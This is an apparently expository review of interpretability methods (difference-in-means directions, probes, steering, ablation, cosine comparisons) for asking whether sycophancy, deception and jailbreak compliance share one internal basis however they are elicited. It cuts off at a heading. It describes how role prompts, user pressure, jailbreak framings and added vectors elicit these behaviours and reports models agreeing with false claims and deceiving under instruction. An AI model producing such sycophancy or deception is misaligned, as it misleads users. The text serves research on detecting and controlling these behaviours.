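# Whether a Behaviour Has the Same Internal Basis However It Is Elicited

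## Eliciting a behaviour and finding its direction

Sycophancy in language models is the tendency to sacrifice accuracy in order to agree with a user. Developers train models against sycophancy, deception and compliance with harmful requests, but users can still elicit all three in several ways. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside models, have produced vectors that correspond to many such behaviours. They usually build each vector from examples of one kind, so it may or may not be related to the same behaviour under other conditions.

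A user might propose eating nothing but dessert and ask for the model's opinion. A role instruction can make the model agree, for example when a system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation) casts it as a companion who always keeps the peace. User pressure can do the same if the user insists or claims that a doctor approves. A jailbreak-style framing can make the usual answer seem out of place, for example by setting the request in a scene where a nutritionist praises the diet. A researcher can also leave the prompt alone and change the model's internal state. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) put the dessert question to Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The model called the diet a great idea when they added a "sycophancy vector" and warned about sugar and fat when they subtracted it.

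Each of these is an elicitation method, a way to get a model to show a behaviour. Fine-tuning, further training on chosen examples, is another. Many of the prompts are scaffolded, meaning they surround the request with a role, a scenario, worked examples or earlier turns of conversation.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both a user's opinion and a jailbreak as irrelevant cues that make a model answer badly when it would answer the clean prompt properly. This is a useful way to set up training, but it describes only prompts and outputs, and even the outputs vary with the method of elicitation. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in models that take images as well as text. In a single turn, a bare statement of the wrong answer drew sycophantic answers 57.91% of the time on average, an appeal to authority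 45.11%, and an appeal to what other people think 39.78%. Under repeated pressure, the appeal to what other people think drew more sycophantic answers than the appeal to authority.

So does the same internal process produce the agreement each time?

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of usually more than a thousand numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called the MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

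The vector at one position, as it runs up through the layers, is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation, the vector's value, for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Both steps add to what is already there. A researcher who adds a vector to the stream is therefore doing the kind of thing the layers do anyway, though nothing guarantees that the layers would ever add that particular vector. An activation also has an address, a layer and a token position: a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model gives 1,600 of them.

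Irpan and colleagues tested how much of a sycophantic cue's effect passes through these activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, multiple-choice questions with a suggested wrong answer, and overwrote its prompt activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The unmodified model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time. Overwriting at every layer and prompt position raised this to 86%, and overwriting at layer 20 alone raised it to 65%. The cue's effect therefore passes through the activations, but layer 20 alone does not carry all of it. The experiment does not show what in those activations produces the effect.

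Most attempts to identify a behaviour's internal basis look for a direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that an activation further along a direction represents more of the concept. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, separates a weak version, on which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, on which nearly all are. Simple classifiers find directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along them changes outputs accordingly. But controlled experiments have also found "onion-like" codes, in which distance along an axis marks a different category rather than a greater amount. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false and the weak one well supported. Whether a behaviour has the same internal basis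 however it is elicited also depends on what Braun calls universality, which requires the same direction to represent the concept in every context. A concept can be linear within each context but have different directions in different contexts.

### Five ways to obtain a direction

A behaviour direction is a vector that a researcher estimates from examples with and without the behaviour. The most common recipe is the difference in means. Collect a set $D^+$ of inputs that show the behaviour and a set $D^-$ of inputs that do not, record the activation $h(x)$ at a fixed layer and position for each, and subtract the averages:

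$$d = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions. Two sycophantic examples have activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 6). Two honest examples have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference in means, sycophantic minus honest, is (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction.

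Researchers choose the layer and token position for this recipe by trial. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and every template token after the user's instruction. They chose as their single refusal direction the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added. Panickssery and colleagues read the activation at the answer letter of a multiple-choice question and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

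*Representation Engineering* (2023) popularised a second method, which uses principal component analysis to find the line along which a cloud of points varies most. For a concept such as honesty, the researcher presents a series of texts and asks the model how much honesty each contains. For a process such as lying, the researcher runs the same material under an instruction to lie and an instruction to be truthful. The direction is the first principal component of the differences between paired activations. Principal component analysis subtracts the average before it looks for variation. The two pairs above, taken in order, have differences (3, 3) and (3, 5), so it would discard their average, (3, 4), and return (0, 1), the line along which they differ. *Representation Engineering* avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The inputs become (3, 3) and (−3, −5), and the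 first component is (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as before, although the match may not be exact with many pairs. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, implement the method with random pairs and no labels. The result is then the direction of greatest variation in the pool, so the method finds the behaviour only if the behaviour is the main thing that varies.

A probe is a classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A logistic probe estimates the probability of the behaviour as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The weight vector $w$ is then used as the direction. Because the probe is trained only to separate the two sets, it can give little weight to a dimension in which the averages differ but the examples vary widely, and much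 more to a small, consistent difference that has no effect on the output.

The vector can also be trained directly. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compares several steering techniques, including one that keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the added vector until demonstrations of the behaviour become likely outputs. Because this method selects the vector only for its effect, a vector that reliably causes sycophancy need not resemble anything in the model when a user's insistence causes the behaviour.

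A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to choose a feature for steering. One is to take a feature already associated with the concept, and the other is to take the feature whose activity best distinguishes positive examples from negative ones. The dictionary exists before anyone assembles examples of sycophancy, so the wording of those examples can lead to the wrong choice of feature but cannot change the feature itself. However, Goyal and Daumé left these methods out of their experiments, citing evidence that the features depend heavily on the training data and that dictionaries often lack a clean feature for refusal.

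### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Steering means adding the vector while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value pushes the activation away from the behaviour. If a new prompt produces the activation (2, 1), adding (3, 4) with $\alpha = 1$ moves it to (5, 5), close to the sycophantic average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it reaches (3.5, 3). Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients reduce the quality of the generated text, which limits the usable range.

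Ablation removes something from the computation to see whether the behaviour depends on it. For a direction, this means projecting it out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}, \qquad \hat{d} = d / \lVert d \rVert$$

The product $h \cdot \hat{d}$ measures how far the activation extends along the direction. For (2, 1) it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0.8, −0.6), which has no extent along the direction. The average of the honest examples, (2, 2), extends 2.8 along it, so ablation leaves the activation past the honest examples, where the model's activations may seldom fall. Siu and colleagues describe a variant that sets the component to its average over the negative examples, which here gives (2.48, 1.64).

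Adding a direction and removing it test different things. *Representation Engineering* distinguishes four kinds of test. A correlation test checks whether the direction predicts the behaviour, and a manipulation test checks whether stimulating or suppressing the direction changes the behaviour. A termination test checks whether the behaviour fails without the direction, and a recovery test checks whether the behaviour returns when the researcher removes the concept and then puts the direction back. A probe with high accuracy passes only the correlation test. Successful steering shows that the vector can cause the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it by another route. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both addition and removal to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, but does not claim that they establish causal mediation.

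### What else the direction contains

Recipes that start from two sets of examples pick up whatever differs between the sets, not just sycophancy. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists other differences: length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task.

Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the first number tracks whether the prompt assigns a role, and the second tracks agreement with the user. Suppose also that the sycophantic examples came from role prompts and the honest ones from plain prompts. The direction (3, 4) then combines role-playing with agreement. A researcher who elicits the same agreement through user pressure, without assigning a role, gets (0, 4). The two vectors point in different directions even though their agreement components are identical. Conversely, if a researcher uses role prompts to elicit two behaviours that have nothing in common, their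 directions will look related because of the roles.

Careful pairing helps keep unrelated differences out of the vector. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs that share the same question and differ only in the final letter, A or B. The activations still always separated by letter, and they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the layers. The effect of the letter cancels in the average if the sycophantic answer is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, but any imbalance stays in the vector. This design also limits comparisons between elicitation methods, because the researcher supplies the sycophantic answer and the model only reads it. The best-known sycophancy vector therefore comes from a setting in which no conversation has led the model to act sycophantically.

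*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) shows how small the behavioural part of an activation can be. The researchers gave 948 social situations to Gemma 2 9B under several persona prompts. Activations for two personas in the same situation, and for one persona in two situations, had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The persona's contribution became visible only after the researchers subtracted the activation for a neutral persona in the same situation. That subtraction removes the effect of the situation but not that of the persona prompt's wording, so a comparison meant to isolate sycophancy from role-playing would need a second role, of similar length and style, that leaves the model honest.

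### Four possible answers

The evidence on whether elicitation methods share an internal basis has to tell four possibilities apart.

One hypothesis is that role prompts, pressure, jailbreaks and added vectors all move activations along the same direction and differ only in how far. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this type, in which a model holds a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the concept, steering shifts the prior belief in it, and the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. Fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, the theory predicted held-out response probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98. This doesn't establish a shared internal mechanism, because the fit concerns outputs, and the effects of two unrelated mechanisms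 that each made the same answer more likely would also add.

**The methods might share one component and each add parts of their own**, as with (3, 4) and (0, 4) above. A vector from one method would then work under another, though less well, and removing the shared component would weaken the behaviour under both. The method-specific parts might only reflect prompt wording, or they might help cause the behaviour, and only intervening on them can show which.

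**Different directions that act through the same later components.** Two vectors can point in different directions at layer 13 and still act through the same attention heads at layer 22. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made vectors for critical roles achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector achieved, while steering toward conformist roles did not reliably increase sycophancy. The critical-role vectors could work because they affect the same later components as the purpose-built vector, or because they overlap with it from the start. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to trace each vector's effect through the later layers, not just compare the vectors where they are added.

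The methods may work through **separate mechanisms with similar outputs**, in which case ablating what one method depends on would leave the others intact. Similar text does little to rule this out. When Jain and colleagues induced three kinds of sycophancy with three personas, a classifier given only the responses identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while a probe on the activations made no errors from layer 14 onward. Distinct activations are still only weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the three kinds used largely the same attention heads.

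## Measuring whether two directions agree

Most comparisons between elicitation methods start from one number, the cosine similarity of two behaviour directions:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. In the two-dimensional example, role prompts gave the sycophancy direction (3, 4) and user pressure gave (0, 4). Their dot product is 16 and their lengths are 5 and 4, so the cosine is 16/20 = 0.8. Its square, 0.64, is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other.

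How large a cosine must be to mean anything depends on the number of dimensions, $d$. If we rotate the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine of two random directions therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.011 for $d$ = 8192. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this baseline, which is 0.014 to 0.018 in its three models, and counts a cosine as above chance if it exceeds $2/\sqrt{d}$. This threshold is low. In 8192 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 is more than twice the threshold, even though the two vectors share only 0.25% of their squared length.

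The baseline also assumes that a direction could point anywhere, but activations vary mostly along relatively few directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective dimensionality of its data at under 100, in a model with 8192 dimensions. Two unrelated directions in a 100-dimensional subspace would typically have a cosine of around 0.1 in magnitude, not 0.011. A safer reference point is the cosine that the same recipe produces for behaviours that should have nothing in common, or for the same examples with shuffled labels.

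Both directions should come from the same layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions in four models with the same directions taken from other layers. The absolute cosine was about 0.5 two layers away and close to chance eight layers away. Only the directions built from risk-taking personas stayed similar, at 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. If the role-prompt direction steers best at layer 12 and the user-pressure direction at layer 20, the cosine between those two vectors could be near zero even if the two methods give similar directions at every layer.

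### What estimation noise does to a cosine

A behaviour direction is estimated from a limited number of examples, so it includes some sampling error. In thousands of dimensions, that error is nearly perpendicular both to the true direction and to the error in any estimate made from other examples. It therefore adds almost nothing to the dot product of two estimates, but it makes both vectors longer, which lowers the cosine between them.

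Write the estimates as $\hat{u} = u + e_u$ and $\hat{v} = v + e_v$. The expected dot product is still $u \cdot v$, while the squared length of $\hat{u}$ grows from $\lVert u \rVert^2$ to $\lVert u \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e_u \rVert^2$. Call the ratio of the old squared length to the new one $r_1$ for $u$ and $r_2$ for $v$. Then

$$\cos(\hat{u}, \hat{v}) \approx \cos(u, v)\,\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

A researcher can measure $r_1$ because it is the expected cosine between two independent estimates of $u$. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) points out that this is the vector form of a correction for noisy correlations dating to Spearman in 1904.

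Suppose the true cosine between the role-prompt and user-pressure directions is 0.8, as in the example. A researcher splits each set of examples in half, builds a direction from each half, and finds that the halves agree at 0.6 for both methods. The two full-sample directions also have a cosine of 0.6. It is tempting to conclude that the directions are identical, since the methods agree with each other as well as each agrees with itself. But a direction from half the examples is noisier than one from all of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) examines for comparisons between models and brain recordings, converts half-sample agreement to full-sample agreement:

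$$r = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}} = \frac{1.2}{1.6} = 0.75$$

Dividing 0.6 by $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.75}$ gives 0.8, the right answer.

The correction is least useful when reliability is low, which is when it is most needed. If $r$ is 0.1 for both methods, two identical directions will show a cosine of only 0.1. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which applies the same correction to correlations across attention heads, treats an effect with split-half reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable and does not read a small correlation there as the absence of a relationship. Dividing by a tiny number does not recover the true value either. When *Measured or Real?* (2026) simulated measurements with low reliability, the product of the two estimated reliabilities was often zero or negative, so the correction could not be computed.

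How noisy are real directions? Varshney's formula for the expected cosine between two half-sample directions is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples per class and $\rho$ is the distance between the class averages, in units of the within-class standard deviation of one dimension. For refusal in a small Qwen model with 1536 dimensions, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, Varshney measured $\rho$ between 33 and 61 depending on the layer, and the halves agreed at 0.98 to 0.99. Refusal is an easy case, because harmful and harmless requests differ in so much. A subtler behaviour with $\rho$ = 5 and the same number of prompts would give 0.51. Behaviours do differ in this respect: Braun found that how a steering vector converges as examples accumulate reflects how steerable the behaviour is.

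So the same cosine can support opposite conclusions, depending on how well repeated estimates of one direction agree. Varshney compressed the Qwen model to 4-bit weights and found that its refusal direction had rotated by more than noise explains, even though its cosine with the original was 0.965. Half-sample directions within the compressed model agreed at 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports the reverse case for emotion directions in a speech model. The "angry" and "surprise" directions were hard to tell apart by cosine, even though theirs was only 0.60, because "angry" directions from separate halves of the ten speakers had a cosine of just 0.65 with each other.

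The correction assumes that estimates scatter around one true direction, which may not hold for vectors found by optimisation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), five training runs for the same function that differed only in random seed produced steering vectors with low cosine similarity to one another and to the vector obtained by subtracting activations. A low cosine similarity between optimised vectors from two elicitation methods is therefore almost no evidence that the behaviour has a different internal basis under each method.

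### Agreement from a shared control set

Noise hides agreement. Reusing one control set can create it.

Take three unrelated random points: $a$, the average activation under role prompts, $b$, the average under user pressure, and $c$, the average of a single set of honest control examples. The two behaviour directions are $a - c$ and $b - c$. Measure positions from a common centre and let each point have expected squared distance $s^2$ from it. The products $a \cdot b$, $a \cdot c$ and $b \cdot c$ average zero, so

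$$(a - c)\cdot(b - c) \approx c \cdot c \approx s^2, \qquad \lVert a - c\rVert^2 \approx \lVert b - c\rVert^2 \approx 2s^2$$

and the expected cosine is $s^2 / 2s^2$ = 0.5. Nothing connects role prompts to user pressure here except that the researcher subtracted the same thing from both. In 8192 dimensions, 0.5 is about 45 standard deviations above the random baseline.

The problem is worse if the control set is unusual. If its squared distance from the centre is $k$ times that of the others, the expected cosine is $k/(1+k)$, or 0.8 for $k$ = 4. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for mathematical concepts and found that those built against a single baseline shared a large component. Subtracting the average over all the concepts instead (centring) removed this component.

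Centring works for Gangloff's 201 concepts but not for a handful of elicitation methods. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if $m$ of them have equal length, the average cosine between pairs is $-1/(m-1)$. That is −0.005 for 201 vectors and −0.33 for four. If there are only two vectors, centring always makes them exact opposites.

The remedy depends on where the shared part comes from. If it is only sampling error in a small control set, using different control examples for each direction removes it. If the controls differ in kind from both behaviour sets, for example plain questions against long scaffolded prompts, new plain questions will reintroduce the same difference. Each method then needs its own controls: honest answers under a role for the role-prompt direction, and honest answers under pressure for the pressure direction. A shared source can also add similarity without a shared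 control set. In the speech study, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions came from using the same speakers for both.

### Weighting dimensions by how much they vary

The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally. If two probes disagree in a dimension where activations barely change, the cosine falls even though the disagreement affects almost no classification. The Mahalanobis cosine weights the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together:

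$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have variances 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, so they would rank most examples alike.

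Ying and colleagues tested both measures as predictors of transfer. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, they trained truthfulness probes on datasets covering several kinds of true and false statements and several kinds of lying, then applied each probe to the other datasets. They scored transfer by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a linear fit accounts for) of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs and could not distinguish a pair with a transfer AUROC of 0.99 from one with 0.60. In simulations with five kinds of data, $R^2$ was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

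Many published near-zero cosines between probes may therefore understate how much the probes have in common. But the Mahalanobis cosine depends on the test set. It can be high for two sycophancy probes on role-play conversations and low for the same probes on arguments with a user, because the covariance is different. It also applies only to reading activations, not to steering them. A dimension that hardly varies cannot help a probe, but steering can push activations far along it, with effects that cannot be predicted from the covariance.

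### Reading a behaviour and changing it

A probe has to separate two classes. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference in means and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within each class. A direction $w$ separates well if the class averages are far apart along it relative to the spread of individual examples, so the best $w$ maximises

$$\frac{(w^\top \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W\, w}$$

Substitute $z = \Sigma_W^{1/2} w$. The expression becomes $(z^\top \Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Delta\mu)^2 / \lVert z \rVert^2$, which is largest when $z$ points along $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Delta\mu$. Hence

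$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

This is the Fisher discriminant, the difference in means adjusted for covariance. It has the same direction as the unadjusted difference if examples spread equally in all directions, but generally not otherwise.

Suppose one activation dimension rises with both agreement and politeness, and another with politeness alone. Sycophantic and honest replies are equally polite on average, so $\Delta\mu$ = (1, 0). Within each class, politeness moves both dimensions together, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. The discriminant is then proportional to (1, −0.9), and its cosine with $\Delta\mu$ is 0.74. It subtracts the second dimension to cancel politeness out of the first, although sycophancy does not change the second dimension. This makes it a better detector than $\Delta\mu$, but if it were used as a steering vector, almost half its effect would be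 to make the model less polite.

The discriminant still contains the information about what changed. The total covariance of the activations is $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of positive examples, and multiplying the discriminant by it gives a multiple of $\Delta\mu$. This also explains much of the Mahalanobis cosine's success. For a test domain with discriminant $w_B$, $w_A^\top \Sigma_h w_B$ is proportional to $w_A^\top \Delta\mu_B$, which measures how far apart probe $A$ puts the domain's two class averages. A probe that puts them far apart, relative to the spread of its scores, transfers well.

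Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap between reading and changing for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

which approaches the difference in means as $\lambda$ grows and adjusts more for covariance as it shrinks. For each direction they measured how well it classified held-out texts and how far it shifted the model's answers. They compared steering effects at a fixed side effect, namely the change in next-word predictions on neutral sentences, so that no direction could win by disrupting the model more.

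Probing worked best with $\lambda$ near the average within-class variance per dimension, where AUROC reached 0.96 to 0.98. The difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times that variance. Across ten depths in each model, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the same direction was best for both.

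The loss from using the wrong direction is less consistent. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and an intermediate direction beat the difference in means by 27% to 56%. Much of that gain disappeared when the researchers probed the same short texts that they steered on, but the best probing and steering directions still differed in all six combinations of model and concept.

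At the probe end of the family, the cosine with the difference in means was 0.25 to 0.46, even though both directions were for the same concept and came from the same texts and the same layer of the same model. If a study of role prompts reports a probe and a study of user pressure reports a difference in means, a cosine of 0.3 between the two directions may therefore reflect only the choice of estimator.

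A low cosine with the difference in means can also make a direction's steering effect look smaller than it is. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect from this cosine and the steering strength its side effects allowed. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00, but the predictions were consistently too low in Gemma. The best probing direction for truthfulness had 0.64 times the steering effect of the difference in means, compared with a predicted 0.33. Gemma's difference in means contains a large component that helps neither to detect the concept nor to change it, and this component lowers every cosine. Two elicitation methods could similarly share everything that affects behaviour and still give dissimilar vectors.

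Gangloff used a stricter standard and found a wider gap. Gangloff compared each mathematical concept's mean-difference vector with the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the cosines ranged from −0.06 to 0.11, mostly the size expected of unrelated directions. For emotions, the average cosine was 0.06 in that model and 0.09 in a larger one. Other researchers have used emotion vectors to steer behaviour strongly, so a vector need not resemble the direction that most increases a word's probability in order to change what the model does.

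### Five probes from the same data

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied sycophancy and deception in Llama 3.1 8B, neither of which Sadeghi and Becker had covered. They kept the training examples fixed and varied the estimator. Four probes used either difference in means or logistic regression, with activations either taken from the last token of the relevant passage or averaged over the passage. A fifth combined logistic regression with learned token weights.

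The deception probes were trained on identical statements of fact under an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and the sycophancy probes were trained on replies to a professor's stated belief. On held-out examples of the same kind, all five had high AUROCs, between 0.948 and 1.000 for deception and between 0.928 and 0.976 for sycophancy. Their scores varied more on examples less like the training data.

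| Probe | Deception: same answer, different scenario | Deception: different answers in a role-play | Sycophancy: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Difference in means, average | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.861 |

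The probe that did best on the role-plays came second to last on sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to averaging over tokens, which dilutes the signal because the sycophantic and honest replies in their data share a template and differ only at the end. They did not test whether the sycophancy probes partly detect that a reply echoes the user, though in 29% of their honest examples the reply agreed with a user who was right.

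The directions differed much more in their steering effects. Bajwa and Poesio steered with the two averaged directions and the one with learned weights, scaling each so that a coefficient of 1 moved the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. They then asked the model whether an honest transcript was deceptive and scored the change in its judgement on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the full difference between honest and deceptive transcripts. At a coefficient of 2, the difference in means scored 1.53, the learned-weight direction 0.56 and logistic regression 0.13, although the difference in means and logistic regression had both detected deception perfectly on held-out examples of this kind. When the same answers appeared in new scenarios, raising the coefficient for logistic regression made the model judge the transcript less deceptive, but no effect in these scenarios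 exceeded a tenth of the full difference.

Two measures of whether steering had worked also gave opposite results. Steering with the difference in means for sycophancy, at a coefficient of 1, made the model *less* likely to judge a transcript sycophantic (−0.53). But the sycophancy of its own replies, as scored by another model, rose from 1.08 to 9.71 out of 10. The replies' coherence fell from 8.58 to 2.88, so the high sycophancy score may be partly due to broken text. Without the coherence score, researchers running a cross-steering experiment could have reported this as a clear success.

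### What transfer, erasure and ablation test

**Probe transfer.** A researcher can train a probe on sycophancy under role prompts and apply it unchanged to sycophancy under user pressure. If it works, the probe is detecting something that separates sycophantic from honest examples in both settings. This may be the behaviour itself or agreeable wording that accompanies it. Failure is limited evidence that the internal basis differs, because the probe may depend on features that best separated its own training set. Ying and colleagues could train one probe that worked across all their datasets, even where probes trained on a single dataset had failed to transfer. A high AUROC can also hide a difference between settings. When Varshney shifted all the scores in a simulation by a constant, AUROC did not change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. User pressure could likewise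 raise the sycophancy scores of both honest and sycophantic replies, and a transfer test based on AUROC would miss it.

In cross-steering, the researcher adds the role-prompt vector while the model answers prompts of the other kind, and compares the effect with that of a vector built from those prompts. Success shows only that the role-prompt vector can produce the behaviour on those prompts. The test also needs a random vector with equal side effects as a control. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying they did not know an answer, random directions alone raised abstention on uncertain errors by 1 to 9 percentage points.

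**Concept erasure** removes the information a probe could use from the activations, then trains a new probe. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe, projects its direction out of the activations, and repeats. LEACE removes all the linearly readable information about a label in a single step. Suppose a researcher erases whatever predicts sycophancy under role prompts, then trains a new probe for sycophancy under pressure. If the new probe still works, the pressure examples contain readable information about sycophancy outside the erased part. If its accuracy falls to chance, all the linearly readable information was in the erased part. Training a new probe each time avoids the main weakness of transfer, which is that the original probe may have happened to choose the wrong direction, but erasure still tests only what a classifier can extract.

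In an ablation test, the researcher projects out the role-prompt direction, elicits sycophancy by pressure, and checks whether it still occurs. If the sycophancy disappears but the model's other abilities remain, sycophancy under pressure depends on something the role-prompt direction contains. If it persists, the model can produce it without that direction, but the two elicitation methods may still share other circuits. Researchers would need to trace the circuits to find out.

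These tests can disagree without any of them being wrong. Transfer can succeed where cross-steering fails, because a model can represent that a user is mistaken in a form that probes can detect but later layers don't use. Ying and colleagues found directions that predicted truth in every dataset they tried, but steering with some of them made correct answers slightly less likely. Steering can also work across datasets whose vectors don't align. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a vector trained on one set of reasoning problems aligned with none of the vectors from other question sets but still worked on one of those sets. That vector came from layer 3, and the comparison used each vector's own layer, so some of the mismatch may come from comparing different layers.

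Depth cannot explain one of Sadeghi and Becker's results. They used a linear map fitted on neutral text to transfer Qwen's direction for not knowing an answer into Gemma. The transferred direction had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own difference in means, but it still raised Gemma's abstention on uncertain errors by 7 points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random one. Its cosine with Gemma's *probe* for the same concept was about 0.1.

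Erasure and ablation can disagree, and either one can suggest a shared basis when the other does not. Suppose that under pressure a model stores the same information twice, once along the role-prompt direction and once in a form that role prompts never produce. Erasing whatever predicts sycophancy under role prompts leaves the second copy, so a newly trained probe still predicts sycophancy under pressure. If later layers use only the first copy, though, ablating the role-prompt direction stops the behaviour. If the second copy is instead nonlinear and later layers use it, erasure can reduce every linear probe to chance while the behaviour continues under ablation.

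## The same behaviour under different prompt formats

The smallest change to how a behaviour is elicited is to change only the prompt's format, such as by replacing worked examples with an instruction or putting the same character in a story instead of a conversation. If behaviour directions change a lot even then, a low cosine between a jailbreak direction and a role-prompt direction is weak evidence that jailbreaks and role prompts work through different mechanisms.

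### Seven prompt types

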